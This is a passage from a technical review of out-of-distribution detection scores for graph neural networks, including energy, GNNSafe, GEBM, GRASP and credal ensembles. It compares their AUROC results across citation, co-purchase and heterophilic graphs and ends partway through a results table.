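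| ogbn-arxiv, synonyms | 71.46 | 85.07 | 50.22 |

Energy averaged higher than MSP on ten of the 11 networks, and about three points higher overall. Most of the tests behind these averages use structural or textual shifts, but some use left-out classes or dates. These results are better evidence for energy than the gaps of less than a point in 2023.

All three scores failed to detect text swaps within a class on Cora. After such a swap, each paper's text and most of its neighbours are still on its own topic, so the classifier's confidence is unlikely to fall much. As with the correctly classified nodes in Coauthor CS, it is not obvious that a detector should flag these papers.

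The effects of propagation were much less consistent. It raised the average AUROC on six networks, including Cora (from 81.60% to 88.45%) and PubMed (from 71.18% to 84.33%), but lowered it on ogbn-arxiv and all four co-purchase networks. On ogbn-arxiv, the average fell from 76.96% to 37.13%, well below chance. When Wang and colleagues propagated the scores of their proposed detector, which also compares each node's text with its surroundings, its AUROC on the same graph fell from 77.99% to 47.65%.

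With strong rewiring, plain energy separated the groups on ogbn-arxiv with an AUROC of 99.89%, but propagation reduced it to 18.64%. Ordinary averaging can hardly explain a reversal this large. The groups' scores barely overlapped before propagation and no edge joined the groups, so averaging within each group should have kept the scores apart.

One possible cause, which may also affect Cora's sparse replacement graph, is that nodes without neighbours look unfamiliar if the program uses zero as their missing average. The benchmark lists 6.9 edges per node for ogbn-arxiv, half the usual number of neighbours, so each citation may count in only one direction. Papers without citations in that direction would then have no neighbours. Wang and colleagues do not test this explanation.

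Propagation harmed detection only under the artificial shifts. On ogbn-arxiv split by date, it improved detection, raising the AUROC from 59.31% to 66.07% for the 2019 test and from 65.13% to 75.51% for the 2020 test.

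## The 2024 comparison over seven kinds of shift, and why energy fails on extreme features

A score that detects one kind of shift can fail on another. The studies described so far used different classifiers for different shifts, which makes such failures hard to trace. In 2024, Fuchsgruber and colleagues tested eleven epistemic scores, including energy, GNNSafe, dropout and ensembles, on seven shifts with the same basic network. Entropy and energy performed almost equally on left-out classes. Under the most extreme noise, both ranked OOD nodes as more familiar than ID nodes, and energy did so more strongly.

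### The design

The seven shifts described in the first section fall into three families. Two shifts withhold classes, either the last in the numbering or those with the most mixed neighbours. Three replace features with mild, strong or normally distributed noise. The other two split the nodes by homophily or PageRank.

The datasets are CoraML, CiteSeer, PubMed, the two Amazon graphs and the two Coauthor graphs, plus a second version of CoraML that replaces each paper's word list with 384 numbers computed from the abstract by a language model. The main results are inductive. Each figure is an average over 25 runs, with five random starts for each of five divisions of the nodes.

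The basic network is a GCN with one hidden layer of 64 units. Entropy, energy and GNNSafe all use the outputs of the same trained GCNs, so only the formulas differ. The comparison in the GNNSafe paper lacked this control. An ensemble has ten networks, and dropout makes 50 passes. For both methods, Fuchsgruber and colleagues report the average entropy across networks or passes as the aleatoric score and the disagreement among them as the epistemic score.

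### Left-out classes

These are the AUROCs, in percent, when the last classes in the numbering are OOD.

| Score | CoraML | Amazon Photo | Coauthor Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, one GCN | 89.7 | 74.6 | 92.7 |
| Energy | 89.9 | 75.2 | 93.4 |
| GNNSafe | 91.6 | 75.6 | 95.8 |
| Ensemble, average entropy | 89.8 | 74.7 | 92.8 |
| Ensemble, disagreement | 73.9 | 80.3 | 87.8 |
| Dropout, disagreement | 49.9 | 50.0 | 49.7 |
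| Graph Posterior Network | 88.1 | 87.3 | 90.3 |

Energy beat entropy by at most 0.7 points, so the overall level of the logits, which only energy uses, added very little here. Averaging the energies over neighbours added 0.4 to 2.4 points.

Ensemble disagreement was 16 points worse than entropy on CoraML but almost six points better on Amazon Photo. The ensemble's average entropy did about as well as a single network's on all three graphs, so training nine extra networks was worthwhile only on Amazon Photo, and only when disagreement was the score.

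In the 2020 dropout trial, Zhao and colleagues suspected that disagreement did badly because the OOD nodes' features had leaked into training. In the inductive setting, the training graph excludes those nodes, so their features cannot leak, yet ensemble disagreement still did badly on CoraML. Its AUROC was slightly higher, at 74.6%, with the OOD nodes back in the training graph. Leakage is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, at least for ensembles. The smoothing that Vieira and colleagues describe remains a possible cause, since it occurs in both settings.

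The dropout results look like the product of an experimental fault. On the two versions of CoraML and on Coauthor Physics, Fuchsgruber and colleagues list 20 AUROCs for dropout disagreement under the various shifts, all between 48.7% and 50.4%. Zhao and colleagues had obtained 58.7% to 78.4% for the same kind of score on left-out classes. If dropout had stayed off at test time, the 50 passes would have given identical predictions and the disagreement would have been zero apart from rounding errors, which would produce AUROCs near 50%. Adding dropout to DropEdge also made almost no difference on CoraML, where the AUROC was 73.0% for DropEdge alone and 72.6% for the combination. These figures are therefore weak evidence against dropout as a method.

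### What changes when the OOD nodes stay in the training graph

The appendix repeats every test in the transductive setting. The setting mattered little for entropy, energy and GNNSafe, whose AUROCs on CoraML moved by no more than 3.3 points under any shift. Detection of left-out classes got slightly worse with the OOD nodes present, and detection of the two milder kinds of noise got slightly better.

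Evidential models gained more from the transductive setting. On CoraML's left-out classes, Zhao's evidential model scored 88.1% in the inductive setting, below energy's 89.9%, and 89.1% in the transductive setting, above energy's 87.5%. These gaps are no larger than the usual variation between runs. Over all seven shifts, the evidential model's average rank among the eleven scores improved from 5.2 to 3.9 on CoraML and from 6.0 to 4.3 on CiteSeer.

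Fuchsgruber and colleagues attribute the improvement to leakage, because evidential training encourages low evidence on unusual nodes. For example, if the withheld classes are in the training graph, Zhao's distance target directly trains the network to give their remote clusters little evidence. A transductive comparison can therefore favour a model whose training objective already used the test nodes.

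### Noise, low homophily and low PageRank

The remaining shifts separate the scores much more clearly. These are the inductive AUROCs on CoraML.

| Score | Mild noise | Strong noise | Normal noise | Low homophily | Low PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 67.2 | 59.9 | 31.7 | 71.3 | 73.0 |
| Energy | 67.3 | 58.6 | 25.7 | 71.2 | 74.2 |
| GNNSafe | 57.0 | 53.4 | 35.3 | 73.1 | 50.6 |
| Ensemble, disagreement | 49.5 | 64.1 | 52.7 | 68.5 | 59.2 |

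Entropy and energy did worse as the features became less realistic, and on normal noise both fell well below chance.

GNNSafe performed worse than plain energy on mild and strong noise. Noisy and clean papers have about the same number of noisy neighbours, so averaging scores over neighbours removes most of the difference used to tell them apart.

GNNSafe also lost almost all of energy's ability to detect nodes with low PageRank. Energy probably detected them because a GCN shrinks the logits of poorly connected nodes, which gives those nodes high energies. GNNSafe averages these high energies with the low energies of well-connected neighbours. Given the doubts about the PageRank test, GNNSafe's 50.6% is not necessarily a failure.

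The number of neighbours seems to affect how badly normal noise misleads the scores.

| Graph | Neighbours per node | Entropy | Energy | Ensemble, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 5.4 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 52.7 |
| Coauthor CS | 8.9 | 34.7 | 28.8 | 60.7 |
| Coauthor Physics | 14.4 | 42.6 | 39.5 | 53.0 |
| Amazon Photo | 31.1 | 44.2 | 42.6 | 55.0 |

Entropy and energy come closer to 50% as the number of neighbours grows. This fits the mixing explanation, because a node's own features matter less when it has many neighbours, so noisy and clean nodes receive similar averages. However, there are only four graphs, and they also differ in other ways, which is not enough to establish the cause. Energy did worse than entropy on all four, by 1.6 to 6.0 points.

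### What average ranks hide

Fuchsgruber and colleagues rank the eleven epistemic scores separately for every shift and dataset, then average the ranks so that each family of shifts counts equally. Over the eight datasets, the mean rank is 4.6 for energy, 5.5 for GNNSafe, 6.0 for ensemble disagreement and 10.1 for dropout disagreement. HEAT, which corrects energy with extra training, is nearly level with plain energy at 4.5. The paper's own method, GEBM, has the best mean rank, 3.0.

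A score can have a good average rank and still fail badly on some kinds of shift. Energy is close to second place overall, even though it ranks nodes backwards under normally distributed noise. A practitioner who expects corrupted features would be better off with a lower-ranked score that never ranks nodes backwards.

The ranking also leaves out entropy, which the study treats as an aleatoric score. Energy had a higher AUROC than entropy in nine of 14 tests on CoraML and Coauthor Physics, but its largest lead was 3.2 points, on low PageRank, and its largest deficit was 6.0 points, on normal noise.

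### Why extreme features look familiar

The cause is the network's last layer. A node's embedding is the list of numbers that the hidden layer passes to the output layer. The output layer is affine, meaning each logit is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant, its bias. The logits therefore have no upper limit, and an embedding with numbers ten times as large can produce logits about ten times as large.

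Suppose the embedding is a single number $h$, there are two classes with logits $(h, -h)$, and training papers have embeddings near 4 for topic 1 and near −4 for topic 2. A typical paper on topic 1 has an energy of −4.00. A corrupted paper with an embedding of 100 resembles nothing in the training data, but its logits are (100, −100), so its energy is −100 and it looks far more familiar than any real paper.

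Features drawn from a normal distribution can easily produce such embeddings. A CoraML paper contains about 50 of the 2,879 vocabulary words, so its feature vector has a length of about $\sqrt{50} \approx 7$. A vector of 2,879 normal draws has a length of about $\sqrt{2879} \approx 54$, unless the program rescales the features first. Strong noise, which includes about half of all the words, gives a length of about 38 but did not reverse the ranking, so length is not the whole explanation.

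Proposition 4.1 in the paper states the problem in terms of probability. $e^{-E}$ can represent a density only if its integral over all possible embeddings is finite. In the two-class example, $e^{-E} = e^{h} + e^{-h}$, which is never less than 2, so the integral is infinite.

In the general case, the weighted sum in any class's logit is zero or more on at least half of the embedding space. The logit there is at least as large as its bias $b$, so $e^{-E}$ is at least $e^{b}$. Because this region is infinitely large, the integral of $e^{-E}$ over the embedding space is infinite.

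The proposition shows only that energy does not rise enough far from the data. This is weaker than showing that energy falls, because the proposition would hold even for a network whose logits never changed. Energy can also rise in some directions. If the logits were $(h, 2h)$, an embedding of −100 would give logits of (−100, −200) and an energy of 100, which correctly makes the node look unfamiliar.

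Ordinary training makes such directions less likely, though, because weight decay pulls the average of the output layer's weight vectors towards zero. If that average were exactly zero, the changes in the logits after a step in any direction would add up to zero. Unless no logit changed, at least one would rise, and the energy would fall without limit as the step grew.

Entropy fails for a related reason. As the logits grow, the gaps between them usually widen, so softmax approaches certainty and entropy approaches zero. Entropy cannot go below zero, but energy keeps falling as the embedding gets longer, which may be why energy did worse than entropy on normal noise.

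Fuchsgruber and colleagues note that earlier studies had observed the same behaviour. In *Geometric Logit Decoupling for Energy-Based Graph Out-of-distribution Detection*, Wang, Yang and colleagues later also found that energy systematically misjudges OOD nodes with long embeddings.

### A penalty for distance

The proposed remedy is the graph energy-based model (GEBM), a post-hoc score for a trained network. It first adds a penalty for embeddings far from the training data. For each class $c$, the method fits a normal distribution to the embeddings of the training nodes, with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$. It then replaces each logit $z_c$ with

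$$\hat z_c = z_c + \gamma \log \mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_c, \Sigma_c),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the one-dimensional example, with means of 4 and −4, a variance of 1 and $\gamma = 1$, the energies change as follows.

| Embedding | Logits | Energy | Energy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (4, −4) | −4.0 | −3.1 |
| 0 | (0, 0) | −0.7 | 8.2 |
| 100 | (100, −100) | −100 | 4,509 |

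The corrupted paper now has by far the highest energy. The logarithm of a normal density falls with the square of the distance, while a logit can grow only in proportion to it, so the penalty eventually outweighs the logit for any positive $\gamma$. The proof of Theorem 4.2 uses this to show that the total is finite. A linear term only shifts the centre of a normal curve, in this example from 4 to 5 for topic 1.

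The guarantee concerns distance between embeddings, so an unfamiliar paper can still have low energy if the network maps it close to a known class. It also requires every covariance matrix to be positive definite, meaning that the embeddings vary in every direction. With 64 hidden units, a full covariance matrix needs at least 65 training nodes per class to satisfy this, so with fewer labels a program has to simplify or adjust the matrix.

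### Energy at three scales

GEBM also changes where the graph enters the calculation. It runs the trained GCN as though every node had no neighbours, so the logits depend only on a node's own features. In the toy graph from the first section, this would recover the alien paper's original logits of (0, 0), which its familiar neighbours had hidden. The method then computes three energies:

$$E_{\text{node}} = -\log \sum_c e^{\hat z_c}, \qquad E_{\text{nbhd}} = -\log \sum_c e^{(P\hat z)_c}, \qquad E_{\text{cluster}} = P\,E_{\text{node}}.$$

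Here $P$ is GNNSafe's averaging rule, applied ten times. The neighbourhood energy averages the logits before combining the classes, while the cluster energy combines the classes first and then averages the results.

Whether we average the logits before or after computing energy matters when neighbours disagree. Suppose a node's two neighbours have logits of (5, 0) and (0, 5), and ignore the penalty and the node's own logits. Each neighbour is confident and has an energy of −5.01, so the average energy is also −5.01. Averaging the logits first gives (2.5, 2.5), which has an energy of −3.19. If both neighbours had logits of (5, 0), either order would give −5.01, so only averaging the logits first distinguishes conflict from agreement.

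This holds in general because energy is a concave function of the logits, so the energy of an average is never lower than the average of the energies. The two are equal only if the nodes' logits are identical up to a constant added to every class. The gap between neighbourhood and cluster energy therefore measures how much the surrounding predictions conflict.

In theory, GEBM combines the three energies with a soft maximum, $\log(e^{E_{\text{node}}} + e^{E_{\text{nbhd}}} + e^{E_{\text{cluster}}})$, so that one high energy is enough to flag a node. The experiments add the energies instead, because Fuchsgruber and colleagues found that this worked better. The two methods can rank nodes differently. A node with energies of −2, −9 and −9 has a soft maximum of about −2.0, so it looks less familiar than a node with −5, −5 and −5, whose soft maximum is about −3.9. With addition, the first node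 looks more familiar, because its energies sum to −20 and the second node's sum to −15.

### What each part contributes

An ablation removes parts of the method to measure their effect. The ablation's AUROCs match the transductive results for CoraML, so they differ slightly from the inductive ones above.

| Version | Left-out classes | Normal noise | Low homophily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain energy from the GCN | 87.5 | 24.7 | 67.9 |
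| Node energy only | 79.2 | 99.7 | 63.9 |
| Neighbourhood energy only | 86.9 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| Cluster energy only | 91.7 | 62.8 | 68.9 |
| All three, no penalty | 90.1 | 1.4 | 71.1 |
| All three, with penalty | 89.7 | 89.8 | 73.1 |

Each energy is best on the shift that matches its scale. Withheld classes form clusters, noise affects single nodes, and low homophily means conflict among neighbours. The combination is not the best on any of the three, and it scores ten points lower than node energy on noise. It is a compromise for someone who does not know which shift to expect.

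Without the penalty, the score of 1.4% means that GEBM almost always ranks noisy papers as more familiar than clean ones. Its logits leave out the neighbours, so the noise is undiluted and the noisy papers look like the most familiar in the graph. Plain energy scores 24.7% because message passing blends noisy papers with clean ones, which partly hides the reversal. Adding the penalty corrects GEBM's ranking. Some noise still reaches clean papers when the method averages over neighbours, which would explain why node energy alone does better.

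In the inductive tests, GEBM improved on plain energy as follows.

| Shift | CoraML, energy | CoraML, GEBM | Coauthor Physics, energy | Coauthor Physics, GEBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-out classes, last | 89.9 | 91.6 | 93.4 | 94.9 |
| Left-out classes, mixed neighbours | 88.4 | 89.5 | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Mild noise | 67.3 | 77.7 | 59.4 | 81.8 |
| Strong noise | 58.6 | 94.5 | 62.4 | 95.3 |
| Normal noise | 25.7 | 86.4 | 39.5 | 72.7 |
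| Low homophily | 71.2 | 76.7 | 56.5 | 61.3 |
| Low PageRank | 74.2 | 57.7 | 82.0 | 60.1 |

Fuchsgruber and colleagues report average gains for GEBM of 5.8 to 10.9 points, depending on the dataset. On these two graphs, the gain comes entirely from the noise tests. When each family of shifts is weighted equally, the average gain on CoraML is 10.5 points. The three noise tests add 11.9 points to that average, and the other four tests together subtract 1.4. For left-out classes, GNNSafe does about as well as GEBM with a much simpler calculation. On Amazon Photo, the Graph Posterior Network scores 87.3%, higher than GEBM's 83.6%.

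The penalty can also help with classification. The exponential of a penalised logit can serve as evidence for its class, and it is close to zero for extreme features. If nodes pool this evidence instead of features, a corrupted neighbour contributes very little. In a test with growing numbers of noisy nodes, this method stayed about as accurate as the Graph Posterior Network, while the ordinary GCN's accuracy fell quickly.

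### Limits of the remedy

GEBM works much better with a GCN than with some other networks. Fuchsgruber and colleagues also tested it with a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, with GraphSAGE, and with the graph isomorphism network, which adds up neighbours' features instead of averaging them. They describe the method as effective on all of them, but the noise results are weaker than that description suggests.

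| Network | Normal noise, energy | Normal noise, GEBM | Left-out classes, energy | Left-out classes, GEBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 26.4 | 86.6 | 89.9 | 91.6 |
| Graph attention | 44.1 | 76.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 |
| Graph isomorphism | 42.8 | 53.6 | 76.5 | 80.7 |
| GraphSAGE | 42.2 | 54.7 | 74.0 | 77.3 |

On GraphSAGE and the graph isomorphism network, GEBM stops the reversal but barely detects the noise. With graph attention, it loses five points on left-out classes.

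GEBM is also no substitute for entropy for finding wrong predictions. In separate tests of that task, aleatoric scores usually did better than epistemic ones, and GEBM performed about as well as other epistemic scores. GEBM leaves the network's softmax probabilities unchanged, so it does not improve their calibration.

Finally, the averaging assumes that neighbours belong to the same class. On a heterophilic graph, neighbours' predictions conflict even when every node is familiar, so neighbourhood energy would be high for ID nodes. Fuchsgruber and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they tested only homophilic graphs. In 2025, Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and colleagues published a follow-up, *Uncertainty Estimation for Heterophilic Graphs*, which drops the averaging. It takes a node's embeddings from the network's layers together and measures how close they are to their nearest neighbours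 in the embedding space.

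## Graphs whose neighbours differ: the GRASP and Credal tests

GNNSafe and GEBM both average over neighbours, so their success depends on whether a node's neighbours are the same type as the node, ID or OOD. Suppose an ID node has an energy of −8 and only OOD neighbours, each at −2, while an OOD node at −2 has only ID neighbours, each at −8. Energy alone ranks the two nodes correctly. One round of GNNSafe's rule with α = 0.5 moves the ID node to 0.5 × (−8) + 0.5 × (−2) = −5 and the OOD node to 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−8) = −5, so their scores are identical. With α = 0.3, the ranking would be reversed, with the ID node at −3.8 and the OOD node at −6.2.

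### When averaging helps

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Score Propagation in Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out when this happens. They model a graph in which two nodes from the same group (both ID or both OOD) share an edge with probability $p_{\text{within}}$, and two nodes from different groups share one with probability $p_{\text{between}}$. Averaging is likely to help if $p_{\text{within}}$ is much larger than $p_{\text{between}}$. If the two are similar, or if edges between groups are more common, averaging is likely to have no effect or do harm.

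The formal theorem concerns the gap between the mean scores of the two groups. For $N$ nodes in each group, it requires

$$p_{\text{within}} - p_{\text{between}} > \frac{1}{N}.$$

The $1/N$ appears because the theorem adds up the neighbours' scores instead of averaging them. Adding them multiplies the expected gap by $N(p_{\text{within}} - p_{\text{between}})$, and the condition makes that factor larger than 1. With 100 nodes per group and probabilities of 5% and 1%, a node has on average five neighbours from its own group and one from the other, so the expected gap grows fourfold.

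A real average divides the sum by the six neighbours, so the gap shrinks by a third instead of growing fourfold. Averaging can never widen the gap between the group means, so it helps only by reducing noise, as in the earlier calculation for GNNSafe. If the noise in the six scores is independent, its spread falls to 41% of the original while the gap falls to 67%, so the groups overlap less.

If the average leaves out the node's own score, it separates the groups better than the raw scores only if the share of neighbours from the node's own group exceeds $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{k}}$, where $k$ is the number of neighbours. This threshold is 75% for a node with four neighbours and 60% for a node with 25, so a bare majority of edges within the groups is not enough.

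Averaging also shrinks the gap more when OOD nodes are rare. Suppose $p_{\text{within}}$ is twice $p_{\text{between}}$. Averaging leaves 33% of the gap when the groups are equal in size, but only 13% with 900 ID nodes and 100 OOD nodes, because even the OOD nodes then have mostly ID neighbours. Rare OOD nodes are therefore harder to detect after averaging, and finding them is a common reason for wanting a detector.

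### Class homophily is a different quantity

As Cai and colleagues argued, class homophily is the wrong measure of whether averaging is safe. In an extreme case, papers on each of two known topics cite only papers on the other, and the same is true of two unknown topics. No edge joins papers on the same topic, so the graph is completely heterophilic, but averaging is still safe because no edge joins an ID paper to an OOD paper.

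In left-out-class tests, homophily does limit the share of edges that can join ID nodes to OOD nodes. Each of these edges joins two different classes, so if 90% of edges stay within a class, at most 10% can cross between the groups. Low homophily allows more crossing edges but doesn't prove that they exist. In Ma and colleagues' results, for example, averaging the MSP scores on a large Wikipedia graph that they classify as heterophilic made detection slightly more accurate, both for OOD nodes joined to their own group (from 56.6% to 60.6%) and for those joined to the other group (from 48.4% to 52.1%).

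### How GRASP adds edges

If edges within the groups help, a detector could add more of them, but nobody knows which test nodes belong to which group. The training nodes, however, are all ID. Ma and colleagues use this in GRASP, a post-hoc method that leaves the classifier alone and changes only the graph used for averaging:

1. Rank the unlabelled nodes by MSP. Treat the most confident 5% as probably ID and the least confident 5% as probably OOD.
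2. For each training node, count its edges to both sets and compute (edges to the ID set) / (edges to the OOD set + 1). A node with six and one gets 3, and a node with four and three gets 1.
3. Select the half of the training nodes with the highest ratios.
4. Add an edge between every pair of selected nodes.
5. Average the scores over the enlarged graph eight times.

The new edges join training nodes, so it may seem odd that they help with test nodes. A second theorem covers this, and the algebra behind it is short. Let $g$ hold the nodes' confidence scores, let $G$ be the selected set, and give each new edge a weight $\delta$. After two rounds of adding up neighbours' scores, the new edges raise the score of test node $i$ by

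$$\delta \times (\text{number of } i\text{'s neighbours in } G) \times \sum_{j \in G} g_j.$$

Test nodes with the most links to $G$ gain the most. If $G$ has more links to ID test nodes than to OOD ones, the gap between the two groups widens.

The formula does not include node $i$'s own confidence, so GRASP largely replaces the original score with a measure of how closely the node is connected to selected training nodes. The distance target in Zhao's evidential model similarly treats distance from labelled nodes as a sign of unfamiliarity.

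### Results with and without averaging

Ma and colleagues tested GRASP on ten graphs with left-out classes, using two-layer GCNs and averaging results over five training runs. They applied it to MSP, energy and KNN, which scores a node by the distance from its embedding to the nearest training embeddings. Chameleon and Squirrel are heterophilic networks of Wikipedia pages joined by hyperlinks. The Cora graph is much larger than the usual version, with about 18,000 OOD test papers. The AUROCs, in percent, were as follows.

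| Graph | Score | Plain | Averaged | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | MSP | 84.56 | 88.02 | 93.50 |
| Cora | Energy | 85.47 | 87.52 | 88.34 |
| Cora | KNN | 70.94 | 73.70 | 91.48 |
| Amazon Photo | MSP | 89.34 | 95.32 | 96.68 |
| Amazon Photo | Energy | 90.28 | 96.27 | 96.35 |
| Amazon Photo | KNN | 84.71 | 92.36 | 97.43 |
| Coauthor CS | MSP | 94.34 | 97.15 | 97.75 |
| Coauthor CS | Energy | 95.67 | 95.82 | 96.64 |
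| Coauthor CS | KNN | 90.13 | 95.47 | 96.52 |
| Chameleon | MSP | 57.96 | 50.35 | 76.93 |
| Chameleon | Energy | 59.20 | 50.42 | 62.04 |
| Chameleon | KNN | 57.90 | 49.76 | 76.32 |
| Squirrel | MSP | 48.51 | 36.21 | 61.09 |
| Squirrel | Energy | 45.07 | 36.49 | 60.66 |
| Squirrel | KNN | 54.68 | 53.99 | 60.24 |

With all three scores, plain averaging improved detection on the three homophilic graphs and worsened it on the heterophilic ones. GRASP improved detection in every case, although its 61% on Squirrel is still poor.

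MSP and KNN score 14 points apart on Cora before GRASP but within about two points of each other after it, and they also end up almost level on the other graphs. We would expect this if most of the information now comes from the edges, and the results on the five large graphs also fit this explanation.

| Score | Reddit2 | ogbn-products | arXiv, years | Patents | Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 46.61 | 70.19 | 47.24 | 46.99 | 54.70 |
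| Energy | 44.13 | 68.13 | 51.35 | 46.03 | 29.02 |
| GNNSafe | 31.99 | 85.66 | 35.30 | 27.35 | 60.32 |
| GRASP with MSP | 98.50 | 93.79 | 81.24 | 72.13 | 77.97 |

On Reddit2, a homophilic network of posts, MSP ranks nodes slightly worse than chance, while GRASP reaches 98.5%. Removing noise from such a poor score could not produce that result. GNNSafe's improvement over energy on Wiki is also less reassuring than it looks, because energy ranked familiar and unfamiliar nodes backwards there, and averaging over enough edges between the two groups can reverse a backward ranking.

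An ablation on the five smaller graphs compared ways of choosing which training nodes to link. Linking the half with the highest ratios gave an average AUROC of 85.2%, compared with 81.2% for a random half and 77.8% for the half with the lowest ratios. Plain averaging of MSP gave 73.4% on the same graphs. About two thirds of the gain over plain averaging therefore comes from linking a random half of the training nodes, and the rest from choosing the half with the highest ratios. Linking the test nodes that MSP had marked as probably ID or OOD gave only 65.9%, because the extra edges reinforced errors in the MSP scores.

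GRASP still misses most of the troublesome nodes, which are OOD nodes connected to ID nodes. On the arXiv graph, it correctly detected only 16.2% of them, compared with 8.3% for MSP and 4.3% after plain averaging.

### Left-out classes on six graphs

In *Credal Graph Neural Networks*, Tolloso and Bacciu (2025) added ensembles to the comparison. They withheld classes from six graphs in the transductive setting, two homophilic (Coauthor and Reddit2) and four heterophilic. The ensemble has two scores, the average entropy of its members (aleatoric) and their disagreement (epistemic).

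| Graph | Energy | GNNSafe | Ensemble, aleatoric | Ensemble, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor | 94.47 | 94.82 | 95.30 | 94.81 |
| Reddit2 | 43.93 | 61.99 | 58.84 | 72.09 |
| Chameleon | 58.25 | 50.42 | 74.00 | 30.22 |
| Squirrel | 44.47 | 35.88 | 58.32 | 59.13 |
| ArXiv | 50.16 | 35.30 | 58.20 | 65.45 |
| Patents | 43.33 | 27.35 | 48.23 | 60.35 |

GNNSafe scores below energy on all four heterophilic graphs, but this does not independently confirm what Ma and colleagues found, because the GNNSafe figures for those graphs match theirs to the second decimal even though the test sets differ in size. On the other two graphs, the figures differ from theirs in one digit (94.82 against 95.82 on Coauthor, and 61.99 against 31.99 on Reddit2). At least one figure in each pair may be a misprint, and for Reddit2, whether averaging helped or hurt depends on which figure is correct.

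The heterophilic graphs are also unusual tests of unfamiliarity because their classes are ranges on a scale rather than topics. The scale is monthly traffic for the Wikipedia pages, publication year for the arXiv papers and grant date for the patents. Tolloso and Bacciu withhold two of the five ranges. A page with a withheld level of traffic may not look unusual, and the classifier performs poorly even on the ranges it was trained on. Its F1 score, a measure of classification quality, is between 46% and 58% on these graphs, compared with 95% on Coauthor. The energy score probably fails here partly because the classifier is weak, and not only because of the edges.

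### Two different tests on arXiv

Averaging improved the energy score's results on ogbn-arxiv in the GNNSafe comparison, which also defined OOD papers by date. Both tests use the same citation graph, so the difference in results must come from the classifier and the choice of years.

In the GNNSafe test, the classifier learns subject areas from papers published before 2015, and the OOD papers date from 2018 or later. Energy starts with a weak but correct signal, at 64%. The two groups are also three years apart, and a paper from 2020 can cite many recent papers, so much of its neighbourhood is not ID.

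In the later tests, the classifier learns to predict the year range itself. Its energy score is at 50% before averaging, so averaging has no signal to improve. The known and withheld ranges also have no gap in time between them. If the class numbers follow the dates, the two withheld ranges are the oldest. Papers cite older papers, so citations would often link the ID papers to the OOD ones.

The direction of the edges may make this worse. Tolloso and Bacciu describe the citations as directed. If a program averages over neighbours in only one direction, each paper's neighbours are nearly all older, or nearly all newer, than it is. Counting the edges between the groups would show how much each cause contributes.

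### Which half of the ensemble to use

Using the better of its two scores on each graph, the ensemble beats energy, KNN, GNNSafe and the other standard detectors on all six graphs, with an average AUROC of 71.1%. But which score is better depends on the graph. Disagreement is 12 points ahead of the other score on Patents and 44 points behind on Chameleon, where it tends to rate familiar nodes as more unfamiliar than OOD nodes. Choosing the better score requires labelled OOD nodes, and a user who had them would have little need for the comparison.

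Always using the aleatoric score gives an average of 65.5%, and always using disagreement gives 63.7%. The Mahalanobis score, which measures how far a node's embedding lies from the known classes and needs only one network, averages 62.6%. Most of the ensemble's lead therefore depends on choosing the better of its two scores after seeing the results.

Tolloso and Bacciu also used an unusual ensemble. They trained 100 networks in a search over settings and kept the best classifiers, so the members could differ in size and even in the type of graph layer. Such members may disagree more than copies that differ only in their random start.

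*Random-Set Graph Neural Networks*, a follow-up by Woodley, Tolloso and colleagues (2026), repeats these figures and adds three graphs. On one of them, Amazon-Ratings, a co-purchase graph whose classes are levels of customer rating, neither ensemble score is more than 1.5 points from chance. The paper also adds CaGCN, a calibration method that adjusts a trained network's logits without changing the order of the classes. CaGCN beats the better ensemble score on six of the nine graphs, with 91.1% against 72.1% on Reddit2, and never falls below 50%. On the original six graphs it averages 72.3% without requiring a choice between scores, slightly above the ensemble's average when the better score for each graph is picked in hindsight.

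The new results need careful reading. Energy's AUROC on Cora is listed as 12.59%, probably because the score's sign was reversed. Reversing the ranking gives 87.4%, close to GNNSafe's 88.9%. Woodley and colleagues also acknowledge the criticism that duplicate nodes in Chameleon and Squirrel leak information from the training set to the test set.

### Credal networks

In Tolloso and Bacciu's own method, the network outputs a lower and an upper probability for each class instead of a single probability. All the distributions that fit within these limits form a credal set. The highest entropy in the set is the total uncertainty, the lowest is the aleatoric part, and the difference is the epistemic part. With two classes and an interval from 0.5 to 0.9 for the first, the entropies range from 0.325 to 0.693, so the epistemic part is 0.368.

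Training fits the upper probabilities on all the training nodes and the lower ones on the nodes that are hardest for the network to classify. The main version, CredalLJ, uses the embeddings from all layers together, because each layer can add new information about the neighbourhood in a heterophilic graph.

| Graph | CredalLJ, aleatoric | CredalLJ, epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 72.37 | 77.67 |
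| Squirrel | 73.89 | 77.04 |
| ArXiv | 65.77 | 63.79 |
| Patents | 70.78 | 60.06 |
| Coauthor | 86.58 | 70.88 |
| Reddit2 | 66.35 | 67.31 |

CredalLJ beats the ensemble on the four heterophilic graphs, though by only 0.3 points on ArXiv. The comparison favours CredalLJ because Tolloso and Bacciu tuned the credal networks for AUROC on validation nodes that included OOD examples, but tuned the ensemble only for classification. The better of the two scores still changes from graph to graph. It is also unclear how much the extra layers contribute. A simpler version that uses only the last layer has an AUROC of 76.29% on Chameleon in one table and 79.29% in another, and the second figure would put it ahead of CredalLJ.

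Credal networks classify known classes less accurately than ordinary networks. On Reddit2, their F1 score on these classes is 27% at best, compared with 79% for an ordinary network, so a practitioner would have to run a credal network alongside the classifier rather than replace it.

Woodley and colleagues instead let the network assign probability to sets of classes, such as "topic 1 or topic 2". Their model reaches 84% on Chameleon and 70% on ArXiv. Its two scores differ by less than a point on seven of the nine graphs, so choosing between them is much less risky, but both scores fall below chance on Patents.

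### Stronger classifiers

The choice of network may matter more than the choice of score. In their 2025 follow-up to GEBM, Fuchsgruber and colleagues used GCNs with connections that skip layers and extra processing within each layer, both known to help on heterophilic graphs. In the Roman Empire graph, nodes are the words of a Wikipedia article, edges join words that are adjacent or grammatically linked, and classes are grammatical roles. JLDE is the distance-based score computed from all layers together. The AUROCs with left-out classes were as follows.

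| Score | Roman Empire | Amazon-Ratings | CoraML |
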